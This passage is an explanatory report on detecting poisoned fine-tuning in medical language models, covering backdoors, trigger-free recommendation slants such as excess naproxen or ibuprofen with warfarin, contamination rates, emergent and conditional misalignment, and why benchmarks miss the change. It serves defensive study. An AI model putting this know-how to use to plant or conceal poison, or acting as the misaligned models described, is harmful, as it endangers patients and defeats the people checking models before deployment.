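# Detecting hidden behaviour changes from poisoned fine-tuning in medical AI before deployment

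## What is poisoned fine-tuning, and what is a shift without a trigger?

Fine-tuning adapts an existing AI model to a special task by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of examples. In poisoned fine-tuning, someone deliberately makes a fraction of those examples wrong or slanted. In medicine the model is usually a large language model, which has learned to predict the next word from a very large body of text and can therefore draft letters, answer questions or summarise a patient's record. Poisoning can change the advice the model gives about ordinary patients while barely changing its examination scores.

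The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question. The candidate model is the fine-tuned model that a hospital or company proposes to deploy.

### From base model to medical model

According to *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), medical models are usually made by fine-tuning because hospitals seldom have enough text to train a language model from scratch. Privacy is another reason, since a hospital can fine-tune an openly available model on its own machines without sending patient data outside. University Hospital Erlangen did this with 14,479 letters from its radiation oncology department (Hou, Bert and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*). The model was given the diagnoses, history and planned treatment from the head of each letter and learned to write the rest, from the salutation to the signatures. Training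 took about 58 hours on two graphics processors.

Other projects come closer to treatment decisions. *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes three open models fine-tuned on records from a set of 20,619 patients. *Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) compares ways of fine-tuning models that predict diagnoses and specialist referrals.

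Each training example pairs an input text with the output the model should produce. In *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Alqahtani, Al-Barakati and colleagues (2025) built 35,851 such pairs from a public database of deidentified hospital records. Their template has four parts: a role (the model is to act as a health care provider), instructions on how to write, the patient's discharge summary as input, and the discharge instructions from the same record as output. The summaries average 1,437 tokens (word pieces) and the discharge instructions 176.

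During training, the computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded output more probable. For an input x and an output made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it raises the sum of log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁), the log-probability of each token given the input and the tokens before it. The sum doesn't measure whether the output is good medicine, so the calculation treats sabotage the same way as careful advice.

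The review *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (2026) contrasts full fine-tuning, which changes every weight and is expensive, with methods that train only a small part. The most important of these here is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. The developer trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, while the base model's own weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where r is much smaller than d or k. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx instead of W₀x. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, W₀ holds about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter about 131,000, under 1 per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the candidate begins as an exact copy of the base model, and any later difference between them comes from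 the training.

Hu and colleagues cut the file for one adapted version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A file that small is easy to publish and pass on. Its owner can also add BA to W₀ and distribute only the sum, in which case a recipient without the base model cannot separate the two.

Suppose a hospital trains a LoRA adapter on 20,000 pairs of discharge summaries and discharge instructions so that an open model can draft advice for patients going home. The drafts read well, but the candidate model recommends naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, to 12 in every 100 patients, when sound practice would be to recommend it to 4. Some of the extra eight have kidney disease, which makes naproxen a poor choice for them.

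### Four explanations for too much naproxen

The hospital may have trained on poisoned examples. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines these as question-and-answer pairs whose answer someone has deliberately made incorrect or harmful. If 1,000 of the 20,000 pairs are poisoned to recommend naproxen, the contamination rate is 5 per cent. But there are also innocent explanations, and poisoning itself comes in two forms. A clean twin, a model fine-tuned in the same way on unpoisoned data, helps to distinguish some of these possibilities.

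| Cause | Patients who get too much naproxen | Would a clean twin do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Only those whose record contains a planted trigger | No |
| Trigger-free shift | Ordinary patients, chiefly those with pain to treat | No |
| Innocent errors in the records | Ordinary patients who resemble those in the faulty records | Not if its own records are free of the errors |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Ordinary patients, along with mistakes on other subjects | Yes |

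A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a tester who does not know the trigger sees a model that seems to work normally. In early attacks on language models, the trigger was often a meaningless string such as "cf". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes how later attacks used subtler triggers, such as changes in syntax.

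A trigger-free shift is a change in behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs. Fendley and colleagues write a trigger as a function T that alters the input, so a trigger-free shift has T(x) = x, which they call an identity trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) distinguishes two groups of inputs, one on which the attacker wants the model to fail and one on which it should behave as before. For a backdoor, the first group is ordinary inputs with a pattern added, and the second is all ordinary inputs. In the naproxen case, the first group is itself made up of ordinary inputs, the records of people with back pain or a sprained knee. Pain relief is the target topic, the medical subject or decision that the attacker wants to affect.

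To find a shift without a trigger, a defender does not have to guess a secret phrase, because any patient with back pain may bring the behaviour out. But there is also no odd string to search for, and Xie and colleagues argue that repeated abnormal text is what makes most backdoors detectable in the training data. The distinction between a backdoor and a shift without a trigger is less sharp than the table suggests, since a trigger can be a concept as well as a string. A workable test is whether an unaltered record is enough to produce the behaviour.

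Innocent errors can change the model in the same way, and Xie and colleagues remark that most fine-tuning data from hospitals are prone to errors. For example, a clinic may have used a discharge template for years that listed naproxen by default, leaving it in 1,000 of the hospital's records. The training sum has no term for intent, so 1,000 honest mistakes and 1,000 malicious copies of them would produce the same candidate model, with the same risk to a patient with kidney disease. A detector can at best find the shift. Finding out whether anyone intended it would require investigating the history of the records.

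Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge through new training, even when the new data are correct. Xie and colleagues measured it by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion weights on 1,300 correct examples, none about fever. Each example included a rationale, the explanation that accompanies an answer. The model's accuracy on Chinese medical examination questions fell from 82.0 to 81.0 per cent with brief rationales, and to 73.0 per cent with long, many-step ones. They suspect the larger drop was partly because the long texts disrupted how a model this small formats its answers. In a separate run with 2,000 correct examples, again none about fever, accuracy fell by 7.5 points on non-fever questions and by 4.4 points on fever questions. Forgetting of this kind spreads across medicine, so a hospital whose model had forgotten that naproxen strains the kidneys would expect it to have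 forgotten things about other drugs too.

Comparing the candidate with the base model instead of the twin can mislead, because fine-tuning on clean data can also change a model's behaviour greatly. Yang and colleagues asked several models whether particular patients should receive the Covid-19 vaccine. Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, recommended it for 8 per cent of patients before any fine-tuning and for 87 per cent after fine-tuning on clean examples. The recommendation rate alone is also weak evidence of poisoning, since the rates for untouched models ranged from Llama-2 70B's 8 per cent to GPT-4's 100 per cent.

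### Three kinds of trigger-free shift

The simplest kind of shift is lower accuracy on one topic. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which degrades a model everywhere, from targeted poisoning, which changes its behaviour on specific inputs. Poisoning a whole medical subject falls somewhere between the two. Xie and colleagues used poisoned examples to lower accuracy by about eight points on fever questions and three on the rest. The attacker doesn't need the model to give any particular wrong answer. A hospital would see a model that is generally competent but unreliable on one topic.

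The naproxen case is a slant in recommendations, where it matters very much which answer the model gives. A slant need not contain a single false statement. Naproxen suits many people with back pain, and a doctor who read the drafts one at a time might approve most of them. The fault is that the model recommends naproxen too often, which no single draft can show. Yang and colleagues produced models with slants of this sort, which recommended ibuprofen too often, advised against vaccination or ordered needless scans. Xie and colleagues group that work with backdoors because, they say, it relied on an explicit instruction to add the drug. That seems to be a misreading. The instruction was used in a separate attack through the prompt and to write the poisoned answers, but the fine-tuning examples paired those answers with ordinary medical requests. The result is therefore a trigger-free shift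 by the test above.

The third kind is a broad change in behaviour that researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model learns bad behaviour in one narrow field and then gives harmful answers in fields the training did not cover. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) documents it in OpenAI's GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad advice in any of several fields. Good advice in the same fields had no such effect, and subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than blatantly wrong advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists poor medical advice and buggy code among the known causes. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), 26.8 per cent of a medically fine-tuned model's 1,344 replies to prompts from outside its training field were misaligned. In the invented hospital, this might appear when a patient asks the discharge assistant about money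 or a family quarrel. A general safety test might catch that, but it is much less likely to catch eight extra prescriptions per hundred patients.

### Who could introduce the poison

An insider can poison training data without special access. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) list people whose ordinary work contributes to the data: radiology technicians, pathology staff, those who document patient records, data analysts and research coordinators. They say such a person can add or alter records within the limits of the job but cannot touch the model's code, the training machines or the deployed system. A data supplier, such as a company that sells medical question-and-answer sets, is in a similar position, except that the same bad examples reach every customer. Fendley and colleagues call poisoning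 by either one data poisoning, because the attacker provides examples and the victim does the training. The hospital still has the examples, the base model and the training procedure, and can go back to all of them.

The publisher of a downloadable model has far more control. Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who maliciously fine-tunes a model and then distributes the weights for others to build into their systems. Such a publisher chooses the training examples and may also change the training procedure itself, which Fendley and colleagues call model poisoning. The hospital receives only the weights and the publisher's description, so it has no training data to screen. Without the original base model and training recipe, it also cannot train a clean version for comparison. If the hospital then fine-tunes the download on its own good records, the poison is already in the model it treats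 as its base, so comparing the model before and after that fine-tuning may show nothing wrong.

A slant towards one drug would make money for its manufacturer, and Yang and colleagues list pharmaceutical companies and health care providers among those who might gain. Lower accuracy on a topic better suits sabotage, for instance of a rival institution. These are inferences from what attackers could do and what they would gain. Abtahi and colleagues describe their own attack scenarios as projections, not documented incidents.

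### The three examinations

Developers commonly judge a medical model by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from professional medical board exams in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, many of them about a patient's case. MedMCQA contains multiple-choice questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. PubMedQA contains research questions that the model must answer with yes, no or maybe from the abstract of a published paper. None of these three benchmarks measures how often a model recommends naproxen.

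### How to read a detector's score

A detector gives each case a score, and a higher score means the case is more suspicious. A case may be a training example, an answer or a whole model, and a good result for one of these does not carry over to the others. Suppose a detector scores four poisoned models 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five clean models 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

AUROC is the chance that a random poisoned model scores above a random clean one. Four poisoned and five clean models make 20 pairs. The poisoned model with a score of 9 scores above all five clean models, those with 7 and 6 score above four each, and the one with 3 scores above two. The poisoned model therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

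To act on the scores, the hospital must choose a threshold. If it flags every model that scores 6 or above, it catches three of the four poisoned models, a detection rate (sensitivity, in clinical terms) of 75 per cent, and wrongly flags one of the five clean ones, a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. If it lowers the threshold to 3, it catches all four, but the false-positive rate rises to 60 per cent. The AUROC is 0.75 in both cases because it depends only on how the scores rank the models.

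When few records are poisoned, most of the records a detector flags can be clean. Suppose a detector of single training examples also had a 75 per cent detection rate and a 20 per cent false-positive rate, and the hospital ran it over its 20,000 records, of which 1,000 are poisoned. It would flag 750 poisoned records and 3,800 clean ones, so about five out of every six flagged records would be clean. The other 250 poisoned records would stay in the training set.

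## How far has poisoned fine-tuning moved medical models?

The invented hospital's slant affects eight patients in every hundred. Researchers have produced much larger shifts in real models, though mostly with a higher proportion of poisoned data than the hospital's 5 per cent.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt from the Mayo Clinic. The team fine-tuned BioGPT, a small model trained on biomedical text, on 65,000 deidentified notes about breast cancer. After training on poisoned examples, BioGPT named unsuitable drugs far more often than clean versions did. One aim was to make it suggest mesna, which protects the bladder during chemotherapy, as a painkiller in place of Tylenol. Das and colleagues call the planted drug name a trigger, but in this attack it appears in the model's answer rather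 than the question, so the result looks like a trigger-free shift. They built their test from only 44 hand-written questions.

### Slanted recommendations

Yang and colleagues tested larger models on whole patient histories. They took 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of deidentified intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and had GPT-4 summarise them. They used the first 1,000 summaries for training and the last 200 for testing. For each patient, the model had to propose a diagnosis and a drug, list the tests needed, and decide whether to recommend the Covid-19 vaccine. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of each model, one on ordinary answers and one on poisoned answers.

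| Share of test patients for whom the model recommended it (%) | GPT-4o base | GPT-4o clean twin | GPT-4o poisoned | Llama-3.3 base | Llama-3.3 clean twin | Llama-3.3 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 88.1 | 99.5 | 20.4 | 99.5 | 100 | 12.9 |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 1.0 | 0.5 | 60.2 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 94.5 |
| Ultrasound | 43.3 | 49.5 | 97.0 | 40.0 | 36.3 | 100 |
| CT scan | 64.2 | 75.0 | 92.0 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 97.0 |
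| X-ray | 60.2 | 71.5 | 98.0 | 74.0 | 87.6 | 100 |
| MRI scan | 29.9 | 45.5 | 97.0 | 36.0 | 46.8 | 98.0 |

Warfarin is a blood thinner, and taking ibuprofen with it raises the risk of serious bleeding. The clean GPT-4o recommended the pair to about one patient in 200, while the poisoned version recommended it to three in five. Poisoned Llama-3.3, a newer Meta model with 70 billion weights, recommended it even more often. Yang and colleagues also found poisoned answers that recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers.

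The size of the shift depends on the clean model's starting rate. GPT-4o fine-tuned on clean data already ordered a CT scan for three patients in four, so poisoning added only 17 percentage points. Clean fine-tuning alone raised GPT-4o's MRI rate by almost as much, from 29.9 to 45.5 per cent.

The other six models in the main comparison, including GPT-4 and a version of Llama trained on medical text, behaved similarly. After poisoning, they recommended the vaccine to at most 2.5 per cent of patients and the drug pair to between 74 and 91 per cent. The pattern also held for 200 patient summaries from published case reports, so it was not limited to one hospital's notes.

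These results probably come from models fine-tuned only on poisoned answers. Yang and colleagues say they used exclusively poisoned data to fine-tune the GPT-4o models they tested on medical examinations, and the table appears to concern the same models. When they varied the contamination rate, the effect grew with it on every task. It levelled off at about 75 per cent for CT scans and X-rays, but kept growing for vaccination and ultrasound. They conclude that an attacker needs a substantial number of poisoned examples, and more for complex medical tasks than for simple non-medical ones. The GPT models were somewhat more resistant than the Llama-2 models, but larger models were not clearly more resistant than smaller ones, since the Llama-2 versions with 7 billion and 70 billion weights followed similar curves.

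The paper gives no contamination rate below which the slant disappears, so we can't use the experiment to determine whether 5 per cent would be enough to produce the invented hospital's eight extra prescriptions. The published intervals (53 to 67 per cent for the drug pair in poisoned GPT-4o) also account only for chance in the selection of test patients, not for how much the rate would change if someone trained the model again on the same data. That variation hardly matters for gaps of 50 points or more, but it could for a gap of eight.

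### Lower accuracy on fever

Xie and colleagues tried to lower a model's accuracy on one topic, fever, instead of slanting its recommendations. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights, and tested it on 3,426 Chinese questions from MedQA. They counted a question as being about fever if the Chinese word for it appeared in the question or its answer options. This gave 183 test questions, including some where fever is only a side detail.

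Fine-tuning on wrong answers without rationales did not lower accuracy on fever questions. In four runs, Xie and colleagues combined 125 wrongly answered fever questions with 2,000 correct examples on other subjects. The base model had answered 79.8 per cent of the fever questions correctly, and the four fine-tuned models scored between 79.8 and 82.0 per cent. Xie and colleagues argue that such an example can damage only the link between one question and one answer, not the rest of the model's knowledge of fever.

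Wrong rationales had more effect. Fine-tuning on 125 poisoned examples that argued for a wrong answer, along with 1,300 correct examples on other subjects, lowered accuracy on fever questions from 79.8 to 71.6 per cent and on other questions from 82.1 to 78.9 per cent. Xie and colleagues also trained a model on 1,300 correct examples alone, with equally brief rationales, which can serve as an unpoisoned comparison. It scored 79.2 per cent on fever questions and 81.1 per cent on the rest, so the poison itself lowered accuracy by about 7.6 points on fever questions and 2.2 points on the others.

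Lower contamination may partly explain why wrong answers without rationales had little effect. Those runs had a contamination rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 8.8 per cent for the run in which poisoning with rationales succeeded. Poisoned rationales also had little effect at 4.6 per cent. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that wrong answers without rationales are harmless.

The fever result comes from a small number of questions. The fall from 79.8 to 71.6 per cent is a drop from 146 correct answers to 131. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop of about zero to 17 percentage points, though comparing the answers question by question would probably narrow it. Xie and colleagues report one score for each setting. Their unmodified base model scored 79.8 per cent on one pair of graphics processors and 77.6 per cent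 on another, a difference of four questions.

A repeat of the experiment on inflammation used a larger test of 577 questions. Fine-tuning on 1,550 examples, 250 of them poisoned, lowered accuracy from 87.0 to 80.6 per cent, a drop too large to be explained by the choice of questions. Accuracy on other subjects fell by 3.5 percentage points. Poisoning the model on inflammation took twice as much poisoned data as on fever, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the base model's stronger knowledge of inflammation.

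Poisoning did not reduce the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' smaller model, which has 1.7 billion weights. It scored 65.6 per cent on fever questions before fine-tuning and between 65.6 and 66.1 per cent afterwards, even with 500 poisoned examples. They suggest that the model had little medical knowledge to lose, and that it still learned something about the subject and the question format from the training set, including the poisoned examples.

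### Correct examples on the same topic

The fever run in which poisoning succeeded contained no correct examples about fever. Xie and colleagues then replaced some of the 1,300 correct examples with correct ones about fever and kept the 125 poisoned ones. Fever accuracy was unchanged at 70.5 per cent with 50 of these replacements, but rose to 74.3 per cent with 150 and 75.4 per cent with 400 (although the paper elsewhere counts only 300). Correct fever examples therefore weakened the poison, but they recovered less than half of the lost accuracy even when there were three times as many of them as poisoned examples.

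Hospital records normally include sound treatment of any common complaint. The invented hospital's 20,000 records would include many people with back pain who rightly did not receive naproxen, and training on those records should weaken the effect of the poisoned ones. A rare disease would have less of this protection because only a handful of records would cover it.

### Number or ratio?

A hospital can protect itself by adding good data if a shift depends on the contamination rate, but this will not help much if the shift depends on the number of poisoned examples.

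A backdoor's success seems to depend mostly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and planted a trigger that made them write gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1, with 8 billion weights, to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the backdoor's median success across five runs at each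 setting.

Xie and colleagues found that both number and ratio matter for fever.

| Poisoned examples | Correct examples | Contamination rate (%) | Fever accuracy (%) | Other accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | – | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| 63 | 650 | 8.8 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6 | 77.6 | 80.0 |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8 | 71.6 | 78.9 |
| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| 250 | 1,300 | 16.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 |
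| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8 | 72.7 | 76.7 |
| 500 | 1,300 | 27.8 | 66.1 | 71.1 |

With 125 poisoned examples, doubling the correct data from 1,300 to 2,600 examples restored fever accuracy almost to the level of the base model. Doubling the poisoned examples as well made the drop in accuracy return. But when poisoned examples made up the same 8.8 per cent of the training data, 63 of them lowered accuracy much less than 125 did. The larger sets of correct data contained some longer rationales, but these are unlikely to explain the recovery because longer rationales tend to lower accuracy by themselves.

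Poisoned examples beyond the first 125 mostly worsened the model's performance on medical subjects other than fever. With 250 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples, the model did almost as badly on those subjects as on fever. The clearest case of damage confined mainly to fever is therefore a single run, which used 125 poisoned and 1,300 correct examples.

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference from backdoors to what the model has already learned. A meaningless trigger appears almost nowhere else in its training, so nothing contradicts the new association. Poisoned examples about fever compete with what the model has already learned about fever and whatever it learns from the correct examples.

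A detail of the backdoor experiment supports this explanation. In fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with one in which the model refuses a harmful request that lacks the trigger. The data they increased a hundredfold were harmless instructions with little bearing on the planted behaviour. Xie and colleagues instead added medical questions, some of which touch on the same knowledge as the fever questions. Both results would follow if only relevant clean data dilute poison, though neither study tested this directly. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether more complex behaviours require more poison.

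The invented hospital's case falls between those tested. Its 1,000 poisoned records are eight times as many as the 125 that damaged Qwen3-4B, but its contamination rate is close to the 4.6 per cent at which 125 records had little effect. Another run suggests that a low rate does not guarantee safety. Xie and colleagues added 115 poisoned examples, this time with rationales of ordinary length, to 2,000 correct ones, a contamination rate of 5.4 per cent. The model answered 68.9 per cent of the 183 fever questions correctly, against 73.2 per cent for a model trained on the correct examples alone, a difference of eight questions.

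### Behaviour outside medicine

Bad medical advice in the training data can also produce emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic health questions, with different mixtures of correct and subtly wrong answers, and then tested it on 44 unrelated prompts, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the answers were wrong. The paper warns that 25 per cent is not a lower bound, because other poisoning experiments have changed behaviour with much smaller shares of poisoned data.

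Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) ran a similar series on GPT-4o in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, but their account is too inconsistent to show where the damage begins. According to the abstract, training data that is 10 to 25 per cent incorrect dramatically degrades performance in the field the model was trained on, but the results section describes the effect of the same amounts as insignificant.

Later work has reproduced the broad effect in open models. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned the 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 on 6,849 examples of bad medical advice and as many ordinary chats. The advice came from a dataset that Turner and colleagues released in 2025 with *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. A language model rated the answers to 56 general questions, and on average it judged 28.5 per cent of the coherent answers misaligned, against less than 1 per cent for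 the base model. Three training runs gave 27.6, 28.2 and 29.6 per cent, so chance in training made little difference in this experiment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, a model trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned replies about as often as the medical model, at 27.3 per cent, and a model trained on risky financial advice reached 34.5 per cent.

Epifano also compared deleting bad advice with correcting it. Deleting a quarter of the bad examples left 26.8 per cent of answers misaligned, and deleting half left 26.3 per cent. When a language model rewrote the same examples to be correct, the figures were 19.5 and 14.1 per cent. Deleting half lowers the contamination rate from 50 to 33 per cent but has almost no benefit, so a hospital that removes part of the poison can't assume it has removed a similar share of the harm. As in the fever experiment, correct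 medical examples did more to counter the poison.

Correct examples also helped after the poisoned training. A short round of training on 1,712 correct medical answers cut the share of misaligned answers from 28.5 to about 2.5 per cent, while the same number of ordinary chats cut it to 14.9 per cent. But on medical questions the repaired models still scored 10 to 13 points below the base model on a 100-point scale, a gap that a test of general conduct would not have detected.

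Two papers give reason for caution about such repairs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the effect and its reversal are. By Epifano's account, the apparently quick recovery largely disappears once the responses in the training sets have matching lengths, though Epifano did match answer lengths approximately. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) suggests that benign data may hide bad behaviour instead of removing it. Models trained on a mix of 6,000 good and bad recipes looked well behaved until a prompt contained cues related to the bad recipes, such as a fishing trip. Epifano did not test whether medical models do the same, but if they do, a test with general questions could miss behaviour that a question about symptoms would bring out.

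### Laboratory poison and hospital records

Language models wrote nearly all the poisoned text in these experiments. Mistakes in hospital records, and perhaps deliberate changes by an insider, would come from people and may not affect a model in the same way. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* that human-written web documents about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while synthetic question-and-answer pairs based on the same documents did. The form of the text may matter as much as who wrote it. Their result also concerns broad misconduct, and a model may learn a narrower change, such as a slant towards one drug, more easily from human-written records.

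The most direct medical evidence comes from older or small models. Yang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and Xie and colleagues lacked the computing power to test models with more than 4 billion weights. Newer models are not necessarily safer, since Llama-3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama-2 models in Yang and colleagues' tests. The attacks also targeted only a vaccine, a pair of drugs, some diagnostic tests, fever and inflammation. None of these studies documents a poisoned medical model in clinical use, so they can't be used to estimate how often such attacks occur.

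## Why do standard medical benchmarks miss the change?

Poisoning can lower a model's benchmark score. Qwen3-4B, for example, lost 3.5 points on its medical exam after the fever poisoning. But fine-tuning on correct data can lower a score just as much, so a tester who sees only the total has no reason to suspect sabotage. Some models with badly slanted recommendations lost no points.

### A small topic in a long exam

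A benchmark score is an average over all the questions, so if accuracy falls by d points on a topic that makes up a share s of the questions, the total score falls by only s × d points. In Xie and colleagues' test, 183 of the 3,426 questions (5.3 per cent) concern fever. The poisoned model's accuracy on those questions fell by 8.2 points, which means 15 more wrong answers and a drop of 0.44 points in the total score.

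Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. For a score of about 82 per cent on 3,426 questions, the standard error (the typical error due to the choice of questions) is roughly 0.66 points. The base model's total differed by 2.0 points between the two pairs of graphics processors that Xie and colleagues used, though part of that difference may be chance, because their settings let the model pick its words partly at random. Even a model that got every fever question wrong would lose only 4.3 points.

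The other seven-eighths of the 3.5-point loss came from questions that do not mention fever, where accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The total therefore fell mainly because the poison also damaged answers to these questions. A poison that damaged only answers about fever would have been much harder to notice.

The invented hospital's slant is smaller still. Suppose 20 of the 3,426 questions depended on the choice of a painkiller. Getting all 20 wrong would lower the score by at most 0.6 points. If the candidate model wrongly chose naproxen in eight more cases out of every hundred, as it does with patients, it would miss between one and two more questions, lowering its score by about 0.05 points.

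An older experiment, now mainly of historical interest, produced a more extreme form of dilution. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) edited false claims directly into a model's weights instead of fine-tuning it on poisoned examples. They changed about 1.1 per cent of the weights and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical claims, including that nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, treats high blood sugar. The model became much more likely to produce the false claims, even when they reworded the prompts.

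They concluded, largely from its unchanged perplexity, that the rest of the model's performance held. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For N tokens it is exp(−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token)), and lower is better. A false belief about one blood-pressure drug affects hardly any of the tokens in that average, so unchanged perplexity is weak evidence that the model's other medical knowledge is intact.

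The result was very different when the false facts matched the exam. Han and colleagues wrote 1,048 false statements, each linked to a question from the United States medical licensing exam, and used them to alter a version of Llama-3 with 8 billion weights. This changed the model's answers to 36.0 per cent of the questions. Some of those answers may have been wrong both before and after. Still, this suggests that an exam can reveal false knowledge when enough of its questions depend on the affected facts.

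### Forgetting can look like poisoning

A tester who notices a fall in the total score still has to explain it, because forgetting can lower the score as well as poisoning. The table compares three of Xie and colleagues' clean runs with two of their poisoned runs, both of which used brief rationales. Brief rationales averaged about 39 Chinese characters, ordinary ones about 299 and long ones about 1,976.

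| Fine-tuning data | All questions (%) | Fever (%) | Other (%) | Gap between other and fever (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 2.3 |
| 1,300 correct, brief rationales | 81.0 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 1.9 |
| 1,300 correct, ordinary rationales | 78.4 | 75.4 | 78.6 | 3.2 |
| 1,300 correct, long rationales | 73.0 | 68.9 | 73.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,300 correct and 125 poisoned | 78.5 | 71.6 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
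| 1,300 correct and 250 poisoned | 74.2 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 1.0 |

The model with 125 poisoned examples had almost exactly the same total score as the clean model with ordinary rationales. Checking only the fever questions does not solve the problem, because the clean model with long rationales did worse on them than the poisoned model. A hospital that required at least 70 per cent on fever questions would have accepted the poisoned model and rejected that clean model.

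The gap between scores on fever questions and other questions is a better signal, because forgetting tends to affect many medical topics, while well-targeted poisoning mostly harms performance on the target topic. Compared with the base model, the gap widened by 5.0 points with 125 poisoned examples and by 2.0 points with long correct rationales.

The gap is very noisy. With only 183 fever questions, its standard error is about 3.4 points for the poisoned model. If we treat two models' answers as independent, the difference between their gaps has a standard error of about 4.6 points, barely smaller than the 5.0-point widening. The poisoned model's gap is only 3.0 points wider than that of the clean model with long rationales, which is well within the noise. Comparing the two models question by question would probably reduce the error, since both took the same exam, but Xie and colleagues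 give only overall accuracies.

Even a larger test would not always reveal poisoning through the gap in scores between the targeted topic and other topics. With 250 poisoned examples, the damage spread so far beyond fever that the gap shrank to 1.0 point, less than in the untouched model. In the inflammation experiment, the base model scored 6.1 points higher on inflammation than on other subjects, and the successfully poisoned model still scored 3.2 points higher. A tester looking for the poisoned model's weak topics would have counted inflammation as a strength.

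Whether a test reveals the change also depends on which model the poisoned one is compared with. In a separate series with ordinary rationales, the base model was 2.6 points worse on fever than on other subjects. Fine-tuning on 2,000 correct examples produced a clean model that was 0.5 points better on fever. When Xie and colleagues added 115 poisoned examples, the model became 1.8 points worse on fever. A tester comparing the poisoned model with the base model would have seen the fever gap narrow by 0.8 points, while a comparison with the clean model would have shown a 2.3-point drop on fever relative to other subjects.

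### Choosing an option and treating a patient

Xie and colleagues' poisoned models lost knowledge, which is the kind of thing an exam measures, but a model with slanted recommendations may still know the right answers. A multiple-choice question describes one case and has one correct answer, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would order a scan across 200 different patients, or how many of those scans would be unnecessary.

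Yang and colleagues' test-ordering experiment is the clearest example. Their poisoned GPT-4o ordered MRI scans about twice as often as the clean model, yet scored slightly higher on all three medical exams: 81.5 against 80.2 per cent on MedQA, 72.7 against 72.4 on MedMCQA, and 64.3 against 61.6 on PubMedQA. These differences are small enough to be chance, so they don't suggest that poisoning improved exam performance. But a hospital that relied on these scores would have no reason to prefer the clean model.

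The marking also discards most of what a model produces. Xie and colleagues marked only the first letter of each answer and ignored any explanation that followed. Other researchers compute the probability the model gives to each option and count the highest as its choice, without having it write an answer. Suppose the probability of the right option falls from 90 to 60 per cent. The model still gets full marks, but it may now give bad advice to many more patients when it writes free text by drawing words according to their probabilities.

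Even models that nobody has tampered with can fail to apply knowledge they have. *When Helpfulness Backfires* (2025) found that language models do not reliably resist requests for illogical medical content, including misinformation, even when they have the knowledge to recognise the request as flawed. The paper concludes that knowledge benchmarks do not measure part of a model's medical risk.

### Poison in the original training data

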